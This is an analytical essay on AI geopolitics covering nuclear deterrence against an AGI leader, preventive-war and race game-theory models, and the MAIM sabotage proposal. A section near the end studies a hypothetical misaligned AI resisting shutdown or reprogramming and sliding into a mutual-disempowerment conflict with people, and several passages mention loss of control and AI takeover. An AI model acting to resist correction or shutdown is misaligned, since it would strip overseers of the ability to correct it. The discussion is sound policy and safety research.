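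Davidson even considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company starting with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world before losing its monopoly on the best AI. This would take about nine months if its capital doubled every month, but almost nine years if it doubled once a year, as he had estimated for the period just after AGI. The slower pace would give governments plenty of time to intervene. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

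The LessWrong comment goes further and argues that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Rivals would have strong reasons to do both. The country could dominate them peacefully only as long as they tolerated its growth, and some would still have nuclear weapons with which to resist, however rich it became.

### Coercing a state with nuclear weapons

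Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however rich or well armed the attacker becomes (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Even a weak state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, which no weak state could do before 1945. To escape this threat, the stronger side would have to destroy the weaker side's arsenal before it could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence.

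Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. In earlier times it would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now deter an invasion without such an ally, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not persuaded it to give them up. Iran, which had no bomb, has suffered two bombing campaigns since June 2025. The comparison supports Fearon, but imperfectly. North Korea can also hit Seoul with conventional missiles, as he notes, and no great power has much to gain by conquering it, whereas world supremacy would be a far greater prize.

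Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can accept more risk, even if it would lose a conventional war. If it is losing on the battlefield, it can still raise the risk or use a few nuclear weapons.

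Suppose that each side would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war, that the target values its independence at 50, and that the leader values ruling the target at 10. Whatever the size of their armies, the target would accept up to a 50 percent risk of nuclear war rather than submit, and the leader would accept only about 9 percent, because a 9 percent chance of losing 100 roughly cancels a 91 percent chance of gaining 10.

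But the amount of damage the leader expects does matter. If better defences cut its expected loss from 100 to 10, it too would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. So the leader may not need a perfect defence to change the result of a crisis. Fearon argues that the weaker state would respond to such partial gains by working to restore its ability to retaliate. This is probably right if the weaker state has time.

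A leader could also make its demands gradually. Fearon limits his claim to interests that the target considers vital, and he concedes that a state with AGI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. That state could then make further demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Carthage gave in by stages until it had no means left to resist. A nuclear state that wanted to avoid this would have to refuse a minor demand, well before its survival was directly at risk.

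### Disarming a state with nuclear weapons

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. To take it away, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers that may already be in the air, and any warheads in hidden bunkers, all at nearly the same time. Fearon doubts that AGI could make anyone confident of success. The attack would happen only once, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. An AI system could run millions of simulations, but people or machines would have to choose the assumptions, and there are no earlier attacks to test the results against.

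The defender can also make itself harder to predict. If a commander privately flips coins to choose a submarine's route, even a superintelligent enemy can't work out the route in advance. Fearon likewise doubts that any AI could predict today whether a war will break out in a given year, because too many small, invisible events affect the outcome.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports it, results in theoretical computer science imply that even quantum computers may be unable to solve the sensor problem in a disarming strike. The attacker has to combine reports from satellites, radars and underwater microphones by deciding which ones refer to the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Adding ten good decoys raises this to about 6 × 10³⁶. A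 defender can keep adding decoys, which are usually cheaper than missiles. In 2025, Geist and Alvin Moon extended the approach to other limits that computation and physics set on superintelligence.

This is a serious obstacle, but it does not make a disarming strike impossible. Mathematicians usually call a problem intractable because no known method solves every case of it quickly. An attacker needs only a good enough answer to one case, and an extra clue, such as the heat of an engine, may eliminate most of the false matches. Fearon's more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. It holds that greater intelligence cannot fully make up for missing information, and that an attacker without the information it needs will not know how many targets it has missed.

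Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defences. Even if a defence stopped every missile, a rival could deliver its bombs another way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Missile submarines could hide in large lakes, out of reach of an enemy's navy. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

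Hidden bombs can deter an enemy only if it knows or suspects that they are there, and then it will search for them. If it finds one, it might well treat the planting as an act of war. A state that began planting bombs abroad because it feared subordination could therefore start the war it wanted to prevent.

Fearon says he does not know what could be done if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders or of most of its people. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. His argument is therefore about disarming or conquering a state whose leaders still make their own decisions. It does not apply to a government that an AI has persuaded to give in.

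### The case that deterrence could fail

Nuclear weapons are becoming easier to destroy even without advanced AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculate in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that, because of improved accuracy, the chance that one warhead from an American land-based missile would destroy a hardened missile silo rose from about 54 percent in 1985 to 74 percent in 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, it rose from about 9 to 80 percent. Better satellites, drones and radar have also made it harder to hide mobile missiles.

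If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, two warheads aimed at the same silo would destroy it 96 percent of the time, but the chance of destroying all of 100 silos would still be less than 2 percent. With four warheads per silo, that chance would rise to about 85 percent. These figures assume that failures are unrelated, which might not be true, because a single design fault or an out-of-date target list could make many warheads fail. Accuracy makes silos vulnerable, but an attacker would also have to find the submarines and trucks that carry other missiles.

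Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lead of a few years in superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear forces. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he compares a future war with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in weeks and lost few of its own soldiers. He suggests that new sensors might find submarines and that swarms of tiny drones might reach weapons behind enemy lines. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy leaves out the main difficulty. The coalition would have had to think very differently about the war if it had expected to lose even one city.

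In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, admits that a state would probably have to undermine mutual assured destruction to gain a monopoly on power. He calls this "a high bar" but thinks there are several ways to clear it. An attacker could combine them, for example by sinking some submarines, keeping orders from reaching others, and shooting down most of the missiles the rest fired.

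Cyberattack is the most obvious way to interfere with the orders. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had large strategic effects because attackers could not predict the results with confidence, had to work around complex secrecy rules and had too few experts. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. For an attack on nuclear command, uncertainty about the results is probably a more serious limit than that shortage, because a government that misjudges the results could lose its cities.

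Air-gapping, or physically disconnecting a system from outside networks, makes such an attack harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control system had no internet connection. Fearon recommends stricter isolation and printed random codes. He adds that an attack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. Fear of hidden malware might also make both sides less willing to start any complicated operation, but that helps peace only if they are about equally afraid.

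The strongest point against Fearon may be that he assumes the weaker side can respond in time. New missile submarines take a decade or more to design and build, while a lead in AI might widen within months. A state can disperse its missile trucks, put bombers in the air and deploy decoys much sooner, and it can plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. But such a plan makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Fearon accepts that measures to restore deterrence could be risky as well as expensive.

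The leader would face delays too. AI might design an excellent drone swarm in a week, but a country would still have to build the factories, train the crews and settle thousands of practical disputes before it could use one. A decisive advantage requires fast production as well as fast research, and rivals could see much of that production from space.

Most countries have no nuclear deterrent. Only nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons, and some of the others rely on an ally's promise to use them. Fearon concedes that AGI could make conventional forces much more effective against countries without a deterrent. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A leader might therefore dominate much of the world but still face several states that it dared not invade, which would make it a vast empire but not a singleton. Such an empire might also persuade more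 countries to build nuclear weapons while they could, and a leader in a hurry would then have a reason to attack them first.

### When leaders believe that deterrence is failing

If Fearon is right and governments agree with him, nobody has much reason to attempt world conquest. A country that fell behind in AI could lose wealth and influence but keep its independence. Fearon concludes that countries have less reason to race for AGI, or to attack a rival about to get it. A singleton could then form only if the nuclear states gave up their ability to resist, whether by choice or because someone had persuaded or manipulated them.

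If he is wrong, and a leader really can disarm everyone else, the outcome depends on who knows about this ability. A leader that kept it secret might disarm its rivals within hours and kill relatively few people. This would be the least bloody way to conquer the world, though its victims would have had no say. But the leader would be relying on an untried operation, and it could lose dozens of cities if it missed a single submarine.

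A frightened government could also believe its deterrent is failing when it is sound. In the same collection as Fearon's paper, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' decisions depend more on what they believe about AGI than on what it can actually do, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A state facing nuclear retaliation should need much more convincing before attacking than the declining state in the bargaining example, which attacked once the risk of collapse passed about 26 percent. It might still put its forces on alert or sabotage the rival's AI programme, as the MAIM proposal envisages.

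Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely, because few governments would think it worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. A dispute over Taiwan, for example, would be much more dangerous if Beijing thought American AI had found its submarines, even if that was false. An American president who wrongly believed the same thing might also press harder than was safe.

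Exaggerated claims about AI weapons are therefore themselves dangerous, and both governments and companies have reasons to make them. A leader that wanted to stay ahead without a war would do better to convince its rivals that the rivals' own weapons could survive an attack. For example, it might stop developing sensors for tracking submarines and let others verify that it had stopped. But a state that wanted to keep the option of disarming everyone else could not honestly offer that reassurance.

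## The period before one side has consolidated its power

The risk of war is probably greatest when rivals can see that one side's lead is becoming decisive and they can still stop it. They have little reason to attack while the lead looks harmless, and little chance of stopping the leader once it is decisive.

Suppose a trailing state would lose 100 units of value from permanent subordination and 20 from attacking the leader. The expected benefit of attacking is 100 multiplied by the chance that the lead will otherwise become decisive and by the chance that an attack would prevent this.

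| Size of the lead | Chance that it becomes decisive | Chance that an attack would stop it | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Clearly visible | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Large | 80% | 40% | 32 |
| Nearly decisive | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |

Attacking is worthwhile only in the two middle rows. If the leader's project depended on a few fragile sites, attacking would stay worthwhile for longer.

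The leader can also use a powerful new capability against its rivals' projects, but only until they catch up. The United States was in roughly this position from 1945 to 1949. One side's preventive motive can also give the other a preemptive one. A leader that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to strike first, and the trailing state may foresee this and attack sooner.

### What would make an attack likely

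Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that affect the pressure for a preventive attack: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025) quotes the list in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

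The size and speed of the expected shift matter because a large and rapid loss of power is hard to offset with concessions. More effective attacks tend to have worse consequences for the attacker. A cyberattack on a data centre is cheap and deniable but may delay a project by only a few weeks, while a bombing campaign might do more damage but also start a war. The bargaining model leaves out a government's belief about whether conflict is inevitable, because it assumes that the rising state will take whatever it can. Real governments distinguish between friends and enemies. Britain would probably not bomb American data centres to stop the United States from reaching AGI, however large the resulting shift in power. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, so a government could think conflict inevitable without expecting an invasion.

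They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state has more reason to think it can catch up. Clark points out that telling policymakers how powerful AGI may become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them ignorant of it seems reckless too.

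Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which this pressure might lead to the use of force. They find that war is unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI already knows that the technology works, while a state trying to stop a rival from getting it must act on a forecast. The state with the monopoly is also likely to be stronger, and its AI might help it attack accurately and defend itself afterwards.

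There is a reasonable argument for the opposite order. A leader that lets its monopoly end may return to equality, as the United States did after 1949, whereas a trailing state that does nothing may lose its independence. The trailing state would then have more to gain from attacking, even though it is less able to do so. Burdette and Demelash's order is more convincing if the leader also thinks equality cannot last and one side will end up dominant.

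The working paper of 2 May 2025 was about the risk of "preventive war", and found it more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is about "preventive military action", and makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks". Both versions call the probability of war low. The later wording is more careful, because a state could sabotage a rival's project or bomb a single site without starting a war. That possibility also makes the conclusion less reassuring than it first sounds, since a low probability of war does not imply a low probability of smaller attacks.

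A related article by Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak covers six ways in which AI might lead to war. RAND's November 2025 summary lists preventive war as one of them. AI could also tempt a newly stronger state to attack, make aggression easier, or cause social upheaval that leads governments to start a conflict abroad as a distraction. It could take military action by accident or give leaders bad advice. Burdette and his colleagues doubt that any of these would directly start a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. The article does not independently support the earlier finding, because Burdette worked on both. Its conclusion also relies partly on nuclear deterrence, one of the restraints that a decisive lead might remove.

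The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper recommends making attacks harder. If developing AGI requires enormous computing facilities, the United States could disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack on a few of them would not stop the project. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make American AI more resilient, as part of a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

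Once finished, this protection should reduce the temptation to attack. But it takes time to build, and a rival that sees the work may prefer to attack before it is complete. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq had fuelled it, partly because a later raid could have spread radioactive material. Hardening a data centre could give rivals a similar deadline. The leading side would therefore be safer protecting its sites early, while its lead still looks harmless.

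### Attacks on a rival that is not arming

Governments may also attack because they are wrong about what a rival is doing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where one state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and its opponent decides whether to attack before the investment pays off.

If a state's opponent can see all of its military investments, there is no war. When an investment would harm the opponent more than a preventive war would, the opponent can credibly threaten war, so the state does not invest. If the investment would do less harm than a war, the opponent tolerates it. War becomes possible when the investment is important and easy to hide. The state may then try to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact, and its opponent, knowing this, may attack without proof that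 the state is arming.

A simplified numerical example shows how often such an attack would be a mistake. Suppose that secret arming would cause the opponent a loss of 100, and that a preventive war would certainly stop the arming but cause a loss of 40. When its spies find nothing, the opponent should attack if it still puts the chance of secret arming above 40 percent. If the other state armed so often that this estimate was always above 40 percent, it would always be attacked and would gain nothing by arming. If it armed so seldom that the estimate was always lower, the opponent would never attack without proof, so the state could arm more often. These tendencies balance when the estimate is exactly 40 percent. The opponent then attacks some of the time when its spies find nothing, and 60 percent of those attacks hit a state that was not arming.

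If the losses from a preventive war were only 20, the balance would be at 20 percent, and 80 percent of these attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, more generally, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against others that are not arming. They apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified mainly by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

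AI fits the conditions for this kind of mistake quite well. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether the company using it has found a better way to train its models. A commercial project may also look much like a bid for military supremacy. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. One side might also overestimate its own strength in a crisis because it does not know that its enemy has already hacked its computers.

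They also warn that a race would leave leaders less time to correct a mistake. States under pressure may automate more of their military decisions, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. This may appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground and fears losing its ability to retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the launch decision. AI could help leaders reason better in a crisis, but a system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it.

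### Whether speed makes this period safer

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether getting through this period quickly would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI.

Kreps bases her argument on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. States that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive assume the worst and may prefer to strike before they fall further behind. She thinks this uncertainty caused the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

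She expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and to find risks in their own plans. Rivals that ran similar simulations might at least agree on the likely results of a move. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible, and instead proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and voluntarily adopt common methods for testing them. She admits the systems could still make errors, or reinforce false assumptions if leaders trusted them too much.

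Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed is dangerous in itself, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change.

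He also thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined government from stealing their models. If he is right, the leader's rivals will usually be close behind and limited mainly by how much computing power they have. Theft might make a decisive lead less likely, but it could also prolong the period when both sides think they can still win.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that, unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than humans by the end of 2027. Faster progress could remove decades of uncertainty on Kreps's timetable, but on Brundage's the uncertain period is nearly over, so going faster would save little time and leave even less for safety.

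Kreps's argument also combines speed with openness. She assumes that governments can see enough of each other's work, such as test results and the computing power used for training, to follow each other's progress. She suggests that states could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use. But she concedes that a state that opens up may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely.

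Openness can prevent mistaken attacks like those in Debs and Monteiro's model, but speed makes power shift further in each period of the bargaining model, which leaves less room for a deal. In a fast and fully open race, a trailing government would see clearly that it was about to lose, and Rendall and his co-authors expect the danger of preventive war to be greatest when a rival's intelligence explosion is evident. Kreps therefore has a better case for openness than for speed. Openness is most useful when progress is slow enough for a worried government to respond without using force.

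### What the formal models assume

Several recent papers use game theory to examine whether states can avoid a race. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a state that holds back and how much it wants to win.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of the game, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable.

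Repeated interaction usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish cheating later, but it may not help here if one breakthrough could end the contest. The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes human control. These dangers could give them a reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI. The sabotage in his basic model therefore results from counting the gains from winning but not the shared risks.

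Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the risks of this period in *The Manhattan Trap*, which criticises proposals for an American project to reach superintelligence first. For the sake of argument, they accept two of the assumptions made by the project's supporters: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. If both are true, China and Russia would have to see the American project as a threat to their existence.

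According to Katzke and Futerman, the project could then avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand its importance, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning. A rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though its motive would be preventive.

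The winner of the race could also lose control of the superintelligence, or the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody race and will race only if it expects the others to. This holds only if each state prefers shared restraint even to winning. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and cared little about the concentration of power at home might prefer to win.

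If governments do have it, inspections that show each one what the others are doing might be enough to prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's view fits present conditions better, since companies that sell AI to the public do much of the most advanced work.

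*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose whether to speed up development at the expense of safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. Both speed up if the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived risk of going faster. If the risk is greater, cooperation can be stable, although they may still race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the risks are great enough to make racing a bad choice for every country, including the likely winner.

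In these models, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once the race has begun. He considers two states that are each about to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its makers intend, and the first state to deploy gains a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. If the other state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

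- First state to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Other state: −(1 − π)D

Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. The disaster harms both states equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a larger possible disaster does not make either state deploy later.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A state that does not strike stays at peace, which counts as 0. It should therefore strike only if the payoff from striking is above 0, which requires a prize greater than

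V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. The table shows the corresponding values for a disaster ten times worse.

| π | Nuclear strike, D = 100 | Nuclear strike, D = 1,000 | AGI deployment, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |

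Fear of nuclear war therefore deters a first strike, but fear of an AI disaster does not delay deployment. Suppose that π is 0.9, D is 100 and the prize is worth 5. A state that deploys AGI first can expect to lose 6.5, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 10 if its rival deployed instead. Tan calls the range of prize values for which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows.

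This bleak result assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. If there were an even chance that the rival would also hold back, the prize would have to be worth about 6.7 to justify deploying first. If the rival were certain to hold back, the prize would have to be worth about 12, as in the nuclear case. Tan's result is therefore a reason to reach an agreement before both states are ready to deploy, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

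Concern about safety can make the race worse. Two rival states may each believe that their own AI is more likely to be aligned than the other's, and so feel a duty to deploy first. In the example, a state that puts the chance of alignment at 90 percent for its own AI and 88 percent for its rival's will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing.

Tan suggests making the first state to deploy pay for the harm it causes, or making it share the prize. With the same numbers, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. But somebody must enforce these rules against a state that has just become dominant, so the commitment problem arises again.

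In Tan's model, states also cannot attack each other. If they could, the size of the disaster would matter again, because a larger disaster would give a state more reason to go to war. In the example, a state would lose 10 on average from a rival's deployment, even if it did not want the prize itself. An attack that was certain to prevent the deployment would be worthwhile if the state's losses from attacking were below 10. A government could therefore attack a rival's AI programme because it feared an accident, even if it did not fear subordination.

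In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

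In a simplified version of their model, the states are evenly matched. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to finish first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause is better if C is above about 2.3, so a state that considers a catastrophe much worse than defeat has a selfish reason to keep it. But if the rival is already racing, joining in is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, as in Tan's model, so racing is better however large C is.

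Roussel and his colleagues describe four situations. If states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less than they fear defeat, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a shared pause but lack the trust to begin one. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. That leader would have a strong motive to attack, since its caution would be helping its rival, but the model does not include attack as an option.

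They also find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be sure that racing would bring victory. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, who see danger in a different doubt, about what a rival is doing in secret. The safest situation would be one in which rivals can see each other's projects clearly but are unsure whether those projects can succeed.

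Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from scientists and polls showing public concern as evidence that states may come to prefer a pause. These are poor evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China believe. Two of the paper's contributors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it can be safe.

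### When the rival is an AI

Rendall and colleagues warn the United States that if it races to superintelligence, a rival might win, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI. A government that speeds up to keep a rival from winning is likely to increase the risks of war and loss of control. If people did lose control, the AI itself might be the agency at the top of the world order.

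Before one side consolidated its power, people and an AI might go through a dangerous period like the one between rival states. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals people do not share. They assume that it can plan ahead and has enough power to do serious harm, but not enough to win a conflict without losses.

People would want to switch off or reprogram such an AI, because it would use valuable resources for things they did not want. Either step would stop it from achieving its goal, so it would have a reason to resist. People who expected resistance would have more reason to act quickly, and the AI could foresee this too. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both.

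Threatening to punish the AI for harming people would not help, because it already expects them to switch it off and so has nothing more to lose. People might break a promise never to switch it off, especially if they grew more afraid as the AI became more capable. Even if the AI believed the promise, the promise would prevent conflict only in some versions of the game, because a right not to be switched off gives the AI only what it takes from people.

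Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The law already gives these rights to corporations, which also pursue goals of their own. No court could enforce a contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other, because the side that broke it would leave nobody to sue. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as people providing computing power in return for a new medicine. After many such exchanges, each side would lose more by ending the trade than it could gain by attacking.

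Trade does not reliably prevent war between states. Germany traded heavily with Russia and Britain in 1914 and went to war with both. Trade between people and an AI also depends on people having something the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. Salib and Goldstein expect this condition to hold for longer than many people think, but an AI that became powerful enough could take what it used to buy. Courts that rely on human power could not stop it, and it would have no need to keep its contracts once it could manage without human partners.

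## Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

A state that is losing the race for superintelligence could try to cripple the leader's AI project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep any state from seizing supremacy. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other and survive.

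"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that governments would try to disable a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence. They would fear that the rival might keep control of the superintelligence and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. These governments would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that physical strikes would be necessary, because a government that expected sabotage would see little point in trying for a monopoly. They think this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and no treaty is needed.

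They also recommend that, to keep sabotage from turning into war, governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build the largest data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and let rivals inspect those centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the aim is to hold off a dangerous bid for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

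MAIM probably does not yet describe how governments think. In the 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees no sign that Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber forces need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. This is probably true, but ordering an attack on a nuclear power is a much harder decision than preparing one, which is routine work for such agencies.

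### Knowing when to act

Rivals can stop a bid for supremacy only if they notice it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. But they think the race itself creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to verify where AI chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

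Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments could misread each other without MAIM. But a strategy that relies on attacking in time needs better information than one that allows a government to wait. Carrying out the threat can also make a rival harder to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but after the 2025 bombing Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites.

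Another objection is that governments would not know what should trigger an attack. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone would recognize a nuclear attack. The usual conditions for deterrence are that a state communicates a red line clearly and makes a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds that MAIM in its current form falls short of these conditions.

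Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line called "intelligence recursion", which a state would cross by having a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They add that red lines can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

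The grid is an imperfect comparison, because a national blackout would be obvious even if the threshold for retaliation was vague. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether AI was doing 60 or 90 percent of a company's research. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, for example, come from the company itself.

Analysts also disagree about how long governments would have to respond. David Abecassis thinks recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer complete supremacy. MAIM would work best if progress accelerated visibly and rivals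 then had several months to react.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a government that knew when to act might not be able to do enough damage. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dispersing a project would add more targets.

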